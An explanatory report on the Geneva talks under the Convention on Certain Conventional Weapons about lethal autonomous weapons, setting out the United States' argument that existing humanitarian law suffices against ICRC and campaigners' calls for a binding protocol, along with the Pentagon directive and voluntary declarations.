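# The United States and the proposed treaty on lethal autonomous weapons

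## The weapons, the convention and the rule of consensus

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need rules of their own. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its 128 parties want binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel and a few others do not, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, as Reuters reported in *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Because the parties decide by consensus, these few states can block rules that the majority wants.

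### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what happens after it is activated. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a pilot picks the target and releases the weapon, although the drone may steer itself and keep its camera on a moving car. Software that ranks likely targets for an officer is also excluded, because the officer decides whether to attack. The operator of an autonomous weapon sends it to an area with a description of what to look for, such as a type of radar or armoured vehicle, and may not know at launch which object it will hit, or when.

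Real weapons do not always fit these categories. Reuters describes the AI-assisted weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as semi-autonomous. Magnus Løvold, a commentator who favours a treaty, writes of civilian deaths linked to "autonomous weapons" in Ukraine. Whether the weapons under discussion are already in use depends partly on how they are defined.

States did not agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon until 4 September 2026, and then only in a working description. It appears in paragraph 25 of a report by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which the parties discuss the subject. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines the wording. The description covers weapons and technical components that, working together,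 can find, choose and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained how he read the text before its adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. He judged a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. On that reading, the text also covers a gun designed for manual fire if it has a mode in which it can find and shoot at targets by itself.

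A weapon can also remain a LAWS when it follows human instructions. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft, already provided that a system still counts when a person has set the parameters of its targets. In den Bosch distinguished two kinds of instruction. If personnel have identified a particular formation, such as one column of tanks on one road, they have chosen the target. But if they tell the system to attack any tank in a valley, the system chooses the target and is still a LAWS.

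Sari considers networks a harder case, where one sensor spots a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third machine fires. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which tied each component to the weapon. The final version requires only that they operate together. In den Bosch held that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this and points out that a sensor that is not itself a weapon might now count as part of one. Even so, the definition is no longer the main obstacle, since the American delegation praised it as flexible and clear.

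### The rules of war at issue

International humanitarian law (IHL), which American documents also call the law of war, limits how armed forces may fight and with what weapons. The parties agree that it covers autonomous weapons. The expert group affirmed this in its first report, in 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the talks. The parties disagree about whether five of IHL's existing rules are sufficient.

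Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. A drone searching for armoured vehicles may strike a tank but not the tractor in the next field. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a lone sniper on the roof of a full apartment block does not justify levelling the block. Precautions in attack require commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians. If destroying a bridge at night would bring the same military gain, a commander should not destroy it at rush hour.

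Two further rules apply to the weapon itself. The first bans inherently indiscriminate weapons under IHL, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can contain. An example is a rocket so inaccurate that its crew can only aim it at a city. The second is legal review, the duty to check that a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. For a drone that picks its own targets, government lawyers might ask for test results showing how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

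The duty of review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, and Türkiye's delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The duty may therefore bind governments on different terms.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions all require a judgement about particular circumstances. A soldier with a rifle makes that judgement at roughly the moment of firing. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must make it earlier, by foreseeing what the weapon will encounter minutes or hours later. The expert group partly addressed this gap in 2023, when it agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. Treaty supporters want these kinds of limits to be binding, while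 the United States maintains that existing duties already apply to the commander.

### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework convention, with general provisions in its main text and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. States adopted it in 1980 and opened it for signature in April 1981, so some sources date it to 1981. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) describe the convention as a way of applying two general rules of IHL to specific weapons: the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

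The convention has five protocols, which deal with weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosive remnants of war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Each protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government that did not block the sixth could still decline to join it.

The parties, called High Contracting Parties in official documents, meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. The fifth took place in 2016, the sixth in 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. The expert group prepares the decisions that the parties make at these meetings. Every party may send a delegation to the group, which is not a panel of independent specialists despite its name. Other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups may also attend.

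### How one objection becomes an outcome

In the CCW a decision passes if no party objects, and nobody has to vote in favour. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate a sixth protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. A plan like this has to pass at least four stages.

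1. The meeting needs a chair, an agenda and rules of procedure. Even the chair of the expert group required consensus under the terms that the CCW GGE on LAWS (2022) recorded: a name goes round in writing and stands if nobody objects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society newsletter, describes states that prevented substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers.
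2. The review conference has to adopt the mandate, and an objection to a single word can hold it up. In November 2026 Russia would not accept "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.
3. The expert group has to agree on its report. Its drafts carried the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could accept forty paragraphs and still withhold them all over the forty-first. In 2021 the group could not agree on conclusions or recommendations, and the fullest account of its discussions was a summary by the chair.
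4. The annual meeting has to adopt the protocol itself, again without an objection from any party. Only after that can governments begin to join it.

Every party has a veto, but it favours governments that think the present law sufficient over those that want something new, because the law stays as it is when states block a decision. A treaty supporter can also veto a weak mandate, but would then be left with none. Much of the bargaining therefore consists of the majority lowering its terms until the last objector accepts them. Austria's delegate complained of this after the September 2026 session, saying in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost.

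According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), by August 2026 66 of the CCW's 128 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. This narrow majority would have been enough to open negotiations under simple majority rule, but the CCW decides by consensus, so one party could prevent them.

Consensus has defenders beyond the states that use it to resist a treaty. At the same September meeting, South Korea's delegate argued that the process must include all the major states to remain practical and effective, and India's delegate made a similar case. A treaty without the main producers of a weapon would leave them free to keep making it. States have added protocols to the CCW since 1980, so consensus does not rule out binding law, but every participating military power must at least acquiesce to a new protocol. Panama has suggested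 looking at Article 8 of the convention, which covers amendments and additional protocols, as another possible route.

Even routine business depends on goodwill. In September 2025, three regional groups reported that they could not find anyone to chair that year's annual meeting. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records that a Ugandan ambassador took the post in October on the understanding that the meeting would be cut to one day, with no general debate.

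### From informal talks to the 2023 mandate

The talks have passed through several forms:

- In 2013 the parties, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.
- In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the formal expert group, which first met in November 2017.
- In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, among them that IHL applies to all weapon systems and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.
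- In November 2023 the annual meeting gave the group a new mandate, with ten days of meetings a year and a report due at the Seventh Review Conference.
- On 4 September 2026 the group adopted that report. The mandate ran out the same year.

The 2023 mandate required the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The word "instrument" is deliberately broad and can mean a legally binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of agreed voluntary guidelines. The mandate also covered only elements that might later form an instrument, and committed no one to creating one. In den Bosch held delegations to those limits when he opened the final session, saying "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

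The phrase let states with opposite aims work on one text for three years while disagreeing about what they had produced. Austria wanted the agreed elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, and repeated its position that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The mandate allows both readings. The group had postponed the question of legal force, and the parties faced it again in November 2026, when any one of them could still block a decision.

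### Why "ban" is loose shorthand

Most current proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons take a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some of these weapons outright. The second permits the rest but regulates them, for instance by limiting where, for how long and against what a commander may use them. News reports and campaigners often speak of a ban on killer robots, which describes the early demands better than the current proposals. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons".

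Proposals differ over what belongs in the first tier. The UN Secretary-General would include systems that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) would add systems that target people directly, and would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A state could support either plan and still keep a large arsenal of autonomous weapons, such as interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles.

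Blanchard and Goussac note that states can use the two-tier structure either in a document that describes existing law or in one that creates new law. France's delegate found both prohibitions and regulations in the September 2026 report, which the United States had joined in adopting. In 2019 the expert group came close to stating a first tier as existing law when it agreed by consensus that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of being used in accordance with IHL.

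The United States opposes any new binding treaty on autonomous weapons, whether it would prohibit some of them or only regulate their use. But it accepts that some of these weapons would be unlawful and that the use of others calls for safeguards, and it has promoted voluntary commitments of its own, notably a Political Declaration in 2023.

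## Whether existing law is enough

Nobody at the Geneva talks disputes that international humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States concludes from this that states need no new binding rules, and it had worked out most of its reasoning by the expert group's first session in November 2017. On 4 November 2026, twelve days before the Seventh Review Conference opened, it submitted a working paper that made much the same argument.

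### The American argument

The argument runs in five steps:

1. IHL already governs every weapon used in armed conflict, whatever its technology. The United States, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), called it a "robust and appropriate framework".
2. The law binds people, not machines. A missile need not work out whether its target is a military objective or whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, because that duty falls on the people who use it. Armies have fired homing missiles for years on this understanding. It is therefore no objection that software cannot weigh proportionality.
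3. Unless a treaty bans it, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. Nobody has established either of autonomous weapons as a class, according to the November 2026 paper, which Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, summarised for Newsweek.
4. Autonomy can make attacks more precise. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States gave the example of software that combines data from several sensors and so lowers the risk of mistaking a civilian object for a target. Its 2017 paper added munitions that destroy themselves when they are no longer needed, and defences that shoot down incoming rockets and so give a commander time to plan a careful response.
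5. New prohibitions would therefore forfeit humanitarian gains. They would hold back "smart" weapons, in the words of the 2024 submission, and favour "dumb" ones that may put civilians at greater risk.

The ICRC accepts the first two steps almost entirely. It too holds that legal duties fall on commanders, who cannot pass them to a machine. The two sides first disagree over the test for an unlawful weapon. American reviewers ask whether forces can use the weapon lawfully "under any set of circumstances", and in particular in its intended role. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires that lawful use be possible in all normal or expected circumstances. A munition that can tell tanks from tractors in open desert but not on farmland could pass the American test as a desert weapon, but it would fail the ICRC's if its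 owner expected to fight in both places.

Even if the American test is right, it is an objection only to a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, which the ICRC does not propose. States have also restricted weapons for other reasons. The ICRC points to the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before armies had used them widely.

The claim about precision is plausible, but many of the American examples involve weapons that a treaty would probably still allow. The United States cites Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on a target that a person has already picked and so fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. It also cites the Phalanx gun and the Patriot system, which shoot down incoming projectiles. The ICRC's proposals would allow such defences, although the condition that no civilians be present could restrict where an army deploys them.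 The American case is strongest for weapons that target people or ambiguous objects more accurately than soldiers can, but the 2017 and 2024 papers give only expected benefits for these weapons and no casualty figures. The gains would also not be automatic, because the 2017 paper says that states need not use a "smart" weapon merely because they have one.

### What changed between 2017 and 2026

The United States has kept the core of its argument but changed its view of definitions. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), it called a working definition unnecessary because IHL applies to any weapon, whatever its label. It also feared that delegates would end up negotiating the scope of a ban. By 2023 a State Department spokesman, quoted by Breaking Defense (2023), was citing "basic disagreements" about which weapons were under discussion as a reason not to negotiate.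 The 2024 submission acknowledged that the lack of agreement about the weapons had led states to diverge on what the talks should produce. In 2025 the United States submitted a paper on the "autonomy aspect" of these weapons.

Treaty supporters suspected that the demand for a definition was a delaying tactic. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, called it a "red herring" for states that did not want a treaty. Events give this suspicion some support. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the wording the expert group provisionally accepted in November 2024 was already close to the Pentagon's own. The United States still opposed a treaty after states agreed on a description in September 2026.

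The United States also came to support writing rules down. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it argued that codifying best practices or setting new international standards was impractical because technology would soon make them obsolete. Five years later, it and six allies proposed draft articles on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The articles would let a combatant rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence, taking into account their likely performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. By 2025 the articles had eleven sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

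In 2024 the United States argued that the time was not right for treaty negotiations and that the group should first clarify the law and then look for gaps. The November 2026 paper proposed five more years of work, but only towards a non-binding instrument.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC has called for new law since 2021. Its proposal, described in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Article 36, would have states prohibit unpredictable systems, prohibit systems that target people, and regulate the rest.

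The ICRC calls a weapon system unpredictable when the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. It is referring to software that keeps learning after launch and to swarms whose members behave together in ways that none would alone. It compares launching such a weapon to "blind firing".

The United States replies that existing law already covers the worst of these weapons. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), it argued that a missile is inherently indiscriminate if an autonomous function makes it strike at random, so any use of it is illegal. But the paper's standard is how accurately and consistently a system performs, while the ICRC also wants the user to be able to explain the system's output. Software that picks the right target in 999 tests out of 1,000, for reasons nobody can explain, might meet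 the first standard but would have difficulty meeting the second.

The ICRC's case against weapons that target people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes immune from attack within seconds. A sensor may struggle to distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to raise it. Even the white flag is ambiguous, because some states, including the United States, read it as an offer to talk, while others, such as France and Belgium, read it as surrender. The ICRC argues that an army that released large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender might in effect be denying quarter, which the law forbids.

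The United States answers with the second step of its argument, that the weapon need not recognise surrender as long as the commander uses it lawfully. The commander could, for instance, confine it to an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery, which cannot recognise surrender either, is fired at an area. The comparison works for a short strike on a place full of enemy troops, but it weakens the longer the weapon stays active, because more people will have surrendered or been wounded by the time it reaches them.

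For the remaining weapons the ICRC proposes limits on several aspects of their use:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only while it carries them, and a weapon looking for buses cannot know when that stops.
- The duration, area and scale of an operation would have limits.
- Forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
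- A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

The ICRC admits that some of the rules it recommends go beyond existing international humanitarian law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to include such rules in the group's text so that it would do more than restate the law.

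### Accountability and dignity

Human Rights Watch (2021) based its call for a treaty on accountability and ethics as well as on IHL, human rights and security. It feared that nobody might be held accountable if a weapon killed civilians without anyone intending it. The operator would not have chosen the victims and might not have been able to foresee the strike, the programmer might have left the project years before, and no court can punish a machine. The ICRC told the expert group in 2019 that autonomy diffuses moral responsibility in decisions to use force.

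The United States denies that there is an accountability gap. It argued in its 2018 paper that machines are "not intervening moral agents", so the people who decide to use them remain answerable. States answer for their armed forces, and developers can be held accountable for wrongdoing in design and testing. The weapon's logs might make an investigation easier than it is after an ordinary firefight.

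Existing law deals well with a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, but less well with an accident. The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) states that unintended harm to civilians from malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". The same is already true of a conventional missile with a broken fin, so autonomy does not create this gap in accountability, but it may widen it if more of the deaths in a war come from machine errors that no individual could have foreseen. An ICRC-style treaty would narrow the gap indirectly, because a commander who launched a weapon outside the permitted limits would have broken a rule even if nobody intended the deaths that followed.

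The objection from dignity would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. On this view, it is wrong to let software select people as targets by their heat or shape, because nobody has considered the person who dies. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions that harm them. It sees autonomous weapons as the extreme case of a practice also found in policing and border control. Human Rights Watch also warned in its 2025 report, in Edwards's summary, that such weapons could discriminate against vulnerable groups.

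The United States replies in its 2018 paper that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. Someone who holds the dignity view can accept every fact in that reply and still object, so better test results will not settle the disagreement. The dignity objection supports a ban on weapons that target people, but it gives little reason to stop a machine from attacking an unoccupied radar.

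### Control or judgment

Treaty supporters sum up much of this in the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2026, over 70 states backed that phrase or the compromise "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute post by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Its position followed the Pentagon's standard, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

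The United States objects that control and judgment are different things. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. A machine can also take control from its user and still do what the user wants. The 2018 paper gives the example of an Air Force system that takes over a jet about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. On this view, control is a means of complying with the law and should not be an end in itself.

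The two standards differ mainly in whether they set a fixed minimum for the commander. The ICRC's version of control requires the commander to be able to predict what the weapon will do, to restrict its targets, area and time, and to keep someone in a position to stop it. A commander who cannot meet these conditions may not launch. Appropriate judgment requires the commander to understand the weapon, use it as its designers and testers intended, and decide in good faith on the information available. How much supervision this takes depends on the weapon and the setting. Against a missile seconds from impact, it could mean none after activation.

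Both sides can find support in the war in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute post, Israel's Lavender system proposed tens of thousands of people as targets, and officers often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Mako and Al-Thani conclude that a flexible standard of judgment can become a formality under pressure. But Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved its targets. The United States had warned about this kind of reflexive approval in 2018. A rule that required only a human decision before each strike would not have prevented it. That would take a rule about the quality of the decision, which neither phrase provides by itself.

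### A loitering munition over a valley

A hypothetical case shows where the readings differ. A commander wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar somewhere in a valley with a few villages, but nobody knows exactly where. The commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition can recognise the radar's emissions and is set to search the valley for four hours.

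This matches the third of three ways of using autonomy that the United States set out in a 2019 paper. In this third way, the weapon attacks specific targets that the commander did not know about when it was activated. The paper's examples are a system that intercepts incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines.

The two sides nearly agree on distinction. The United States holds that the commander complies by intending to hit military radars, provided that the munition finds them reliably, and its 2018 paper notes that enemy radars can emit signals not generally found among civilian objects. The ICRC classes military radars as military by nature, so the munition meets its proposed limit on targets. The ICRC would insist that the commander also know what else in the valley could trigger the weapon, such as a civilian airfield's radar. The two sides would disagree if the commander sent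 the munition after the pickup trucks that supply the radar. The ICRC would rule this out because fleeing villagers drive the same kind of truck. Under the American reading, the attack's legality would depend on how well the munition could tell the supply trucks from the villagers' and on what alternatives the commander had.

They also disagree about proportionality. Suppose the radar is equally likely to be in any of ten places, nine in open fields and one beside a clinic, where a strike would kill about twenty civilians. Averaged over the mission, the expected loss is two lives. The United States weighs the harm expected from using the weapon against the expected advantage, including the possibility that the enemy may have to divert resources or move its forces. It also holds that merely activating a weapon might not be an "attack". Its papers neither prescribe nor rule out averaging the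 harm in this way, and two expected deaths might not be excessive for destroying a radar that endangers every aircraft in the region.

The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, and requires every possible strike to be lawful. The commander must therefore ask whether twenty deaths would be excessive for this one radar. If so, the commander must exclude the clinic from the search area or keep the munition on the ground. In support, the ICRC cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine.

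The duty of precautions might lead an American commander to exclude the clinic anyway. The United States lists changes to the place or time of an operation, warnings, monitoring and self-destruction among the precautions a commander may need to take, but only where they are feasible. Suppose the enemy jams the radio link after an hour. Monitoring is no longer feasible, but on the American reading the munition may still lawfully complete its search if the commander took reasonable care beforehand. The ICRC's proposals would require it to disable itself if nobody could stop it in time. They would probably have forbidden the flight, because people live in the valley.

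The same problem arises if a ceasefire comes into force after a weapon is launched. The 2018 paper describes a strike on an authorised target as "unintended" in that case. To prevent this, Pentagon policy requires weapons to finish within the time their commanders intended and, if they can't, to stop or request further instructions. The ICRC would make a limit of this kind a treaty obligation.

### From "the law applies" to "the law is enough"

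Two conscientious legal advisers could apply the same three rules to the valley and disagree about whether the munition may be launched. So the fact that IHL applies does not show that it is specific enough. The United States has partly conceded this, since its 2024 submission urged states to go beyond reaffirming that the law applies and to spell out how it applies.

Some of the safeguards in the American argument are also, by the United States' own account, not legal duties. The 2017 paper states that the law of war does not require rigorous testing "as such", and the 2020 commentaries deny that the duty to review new weapons binds states outside Additional Protocol I. The United States tests and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A less careful government could skip the tests, and on this reading that alone would not break any rule. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation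 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to draft wording that might have given safeguards across a weapon's life less weight than the rest of the text.

Vagueness is not always a defect, however. The proportionality rule is no more exact for artillery than for autonomous weapons, and a general rule still applies when new technology would make a list of permitted sensors obsolete. States can also make a general rule more precise by agreeing on guidance, without a treaty.

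Even if the law has a gap, governments would not necessarily obey a treaty that filled it. Some would not join, and an army that already bombs clinics in breach of IHL is unlikely to be deterred by a limit on flight times. Compliance would be hard to check, because the same airframe can carry software that waits for a human decision or software that does not. The Future of Life Institute notes that rival powers agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it.

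A clear rule can still influence governments that intend to comply, because their engineers will know what not to build and their lawyers what to refuse. The ICRC argues that such rules work best before armies come to depend on a weapon. It may be too late for weapons that seek out radars, which armed forces already use. According to the ICRC, armies still use autonomous weapons mainly against objects, so a ban on those that target people is more likely to come in time.

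## Voluntary rules in place of a treaty

Since 2012 the United States has written or backed four texts that set rules for autonomous weapons without a treaty. The first consists of orders to the Pentagon alone, while the other three describe what governments in general should do. None of them adds to a state's obligations under international law. In November 2026 the United States proposed five more years of work on another text of the same kind.

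### Directive 3000.09

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It applies to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses such weapons. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

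The design rules start from the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The controls must show a trained operator which actions the system will take by itself and how to switch its functions on and off. Engineers must protect the weapon against hacking and tampering. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again when the software changes. The Directive accepts some risk of error, since its goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

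Most new autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews:

1. Before formal development, three officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief. The three then examine the test results, the training and a completed legal review.

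All three must approve the weapon at each stage before it can proceed. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment restarts the process.

Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a crewed ship. A new munition that searches a valley for a type of radar would need both reviews, because under the Directive choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

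Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It also does not require a person to approve each attack, and Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials often say it does. In June 2026, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still said that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

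An officer who fields a weapon without the required approval answers to superiors. The Directive sets no penalty of its own, and neither other governments nor the victims of an attack can enforce it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but judged the Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The eleven guiding principles

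The expert group adopted its guiding principles in 2019, and the CCW's annual meeting endorsed them that November. Besides affirming that IHL applies and that humans remain responsible, the principles call for a responsible chain of command, legal reviews of new weapons, protection against hacking and theft, and risk assessments during design and testing. A few concern the debate itself, such as those against attributing human qualities to machines and against letting policy hold back peaceful uses of the technology.

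The CCW decides by consensus, so Russia and China accepted the principles along with every other member. Getting everyone to agree required vague wording. The principles call for risk assessments but set no limit on acceptable risk. A state that ignores them faces no consequence unless it also breaks existing law.

That March, Human Rights Watch (2019) objected to a draft because it referred to "crafting potential policy measures" but contained none. The draft also did not mention a treaty as a possible goal, although most states present had called for one. The United States (2020) saw the principles as a base to build on. It wanted the group to study how armed forces had already used autonomous functions, to clarify what IHL requires.

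### The draft articles of 2023

American proposals then became more detailed. The United States suggested a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 and joined five allies in proposing "principles and good practices" in 2022. In 2023 it submitted draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

The articles use the language of a treaty and follow the two-tier approach. In the first tier, as the United States later summarised it, nobody may design an autonomous weapon to do any of the following:

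- target civilians or spread terror among them
- carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

Under the second tier, which covers use, commanders must intend either to strike military objectives or to operate the weapon within a place that is itself a military objective, such as a mountain pass, to keep enemy forces out.

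Because of the word "invariably", the prohibition would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten, even if existing law forbade each of those nine attacks. The sponsors meant only to clarify the law and suggest ways of complying with it, so a state that broke one of the prohibitions would usually be breaching international humanitarian law already, while a state that skipped a recommended measure might not be.

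The expert group did not adopt the articles or the competing proposals from other states. In May 2023 it settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions about compliance with existing law, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law.

### The Political Declaration

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy outside the CCW, during an international summit on military AI in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It revised the declaration that November, reducing twelve practices to ten measures and dropping a pledge of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

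Governments that endorse the Declaration agree to review the legality of their military AI and to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They also promise to reduce unintended bias, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Many of these measures follow the Pentagon's policies.

The Declaration has one clear advantage over the proposed treaty because it covers every military use of AI, from logistics to intelligence analysis. It applies, for instance, to software that recommends targets to an officer, which a treaty on LAWS might not cover.

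In late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 governments that had endorsed the Declaration, but not China or Russia. The Declaration's standing under the present administration is unclear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a broad revision of policy on military AI but does not mention it.

No inspector checks whether endorsers keep their promises, and there is no complaints procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* ranked the original commitments among the weakest any state had put forward in the UN talks.

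### The case for a non-binding text

According to Edwards, the working paper of 4 November 2026 gave two reasons for preferring a non-binding instrument. States could adopt and update the rules faster as technology and military practice changed. They would also avoid creating separate legal regimes that applied only to countries that ratified a treaty. The Review Conference later that month left the form of the instrument undecided.

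Voluntary rules can be faster to adopt and revise than a treaty, but they are not always. Governments have to ratify a treaty after negotiating it, while the State Department rewrote its Declaration within nine months. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on military AI can be out of date six months after its adoption. But in the CCW, a non-binding text needs consensus just as a protocol does, and the American proposal allowed five years for it. The Pentagon also left its Directive largely unchanged for a decade. When it reissued the text, Horowitz attributed the timing to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", according to Breaking Defense, and described the changes as relatively minor.

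The second reason is accurate but incomplete. A non-binding text avoids the division only because it binds nobody, and it can still divide states in practice, as the Declaration did when some governments endorsed it and others did not. The guiding principles avoided such a split, but only because they required little of states.

A third argument dates from 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the United States feared that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that complied. Voluntary rules also restrain only those who follow them, but a government can drop them quickly if a rival gains an advantage by ignoring them. A general worried about being the only one to comply would value this freedom, while a neighbouring country that wanted protection from the weapons would see it as the main defect.

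### The order to rewrite the Directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year afterwards. Before then, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel it only once a decade.

The order leaves open whether the new rules should be looser. The White House wants to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also demands rigorous testing, controllable systems and accountable commanders. The same memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance, and states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

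Other decisions that year pointed towards fewer restrictions. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

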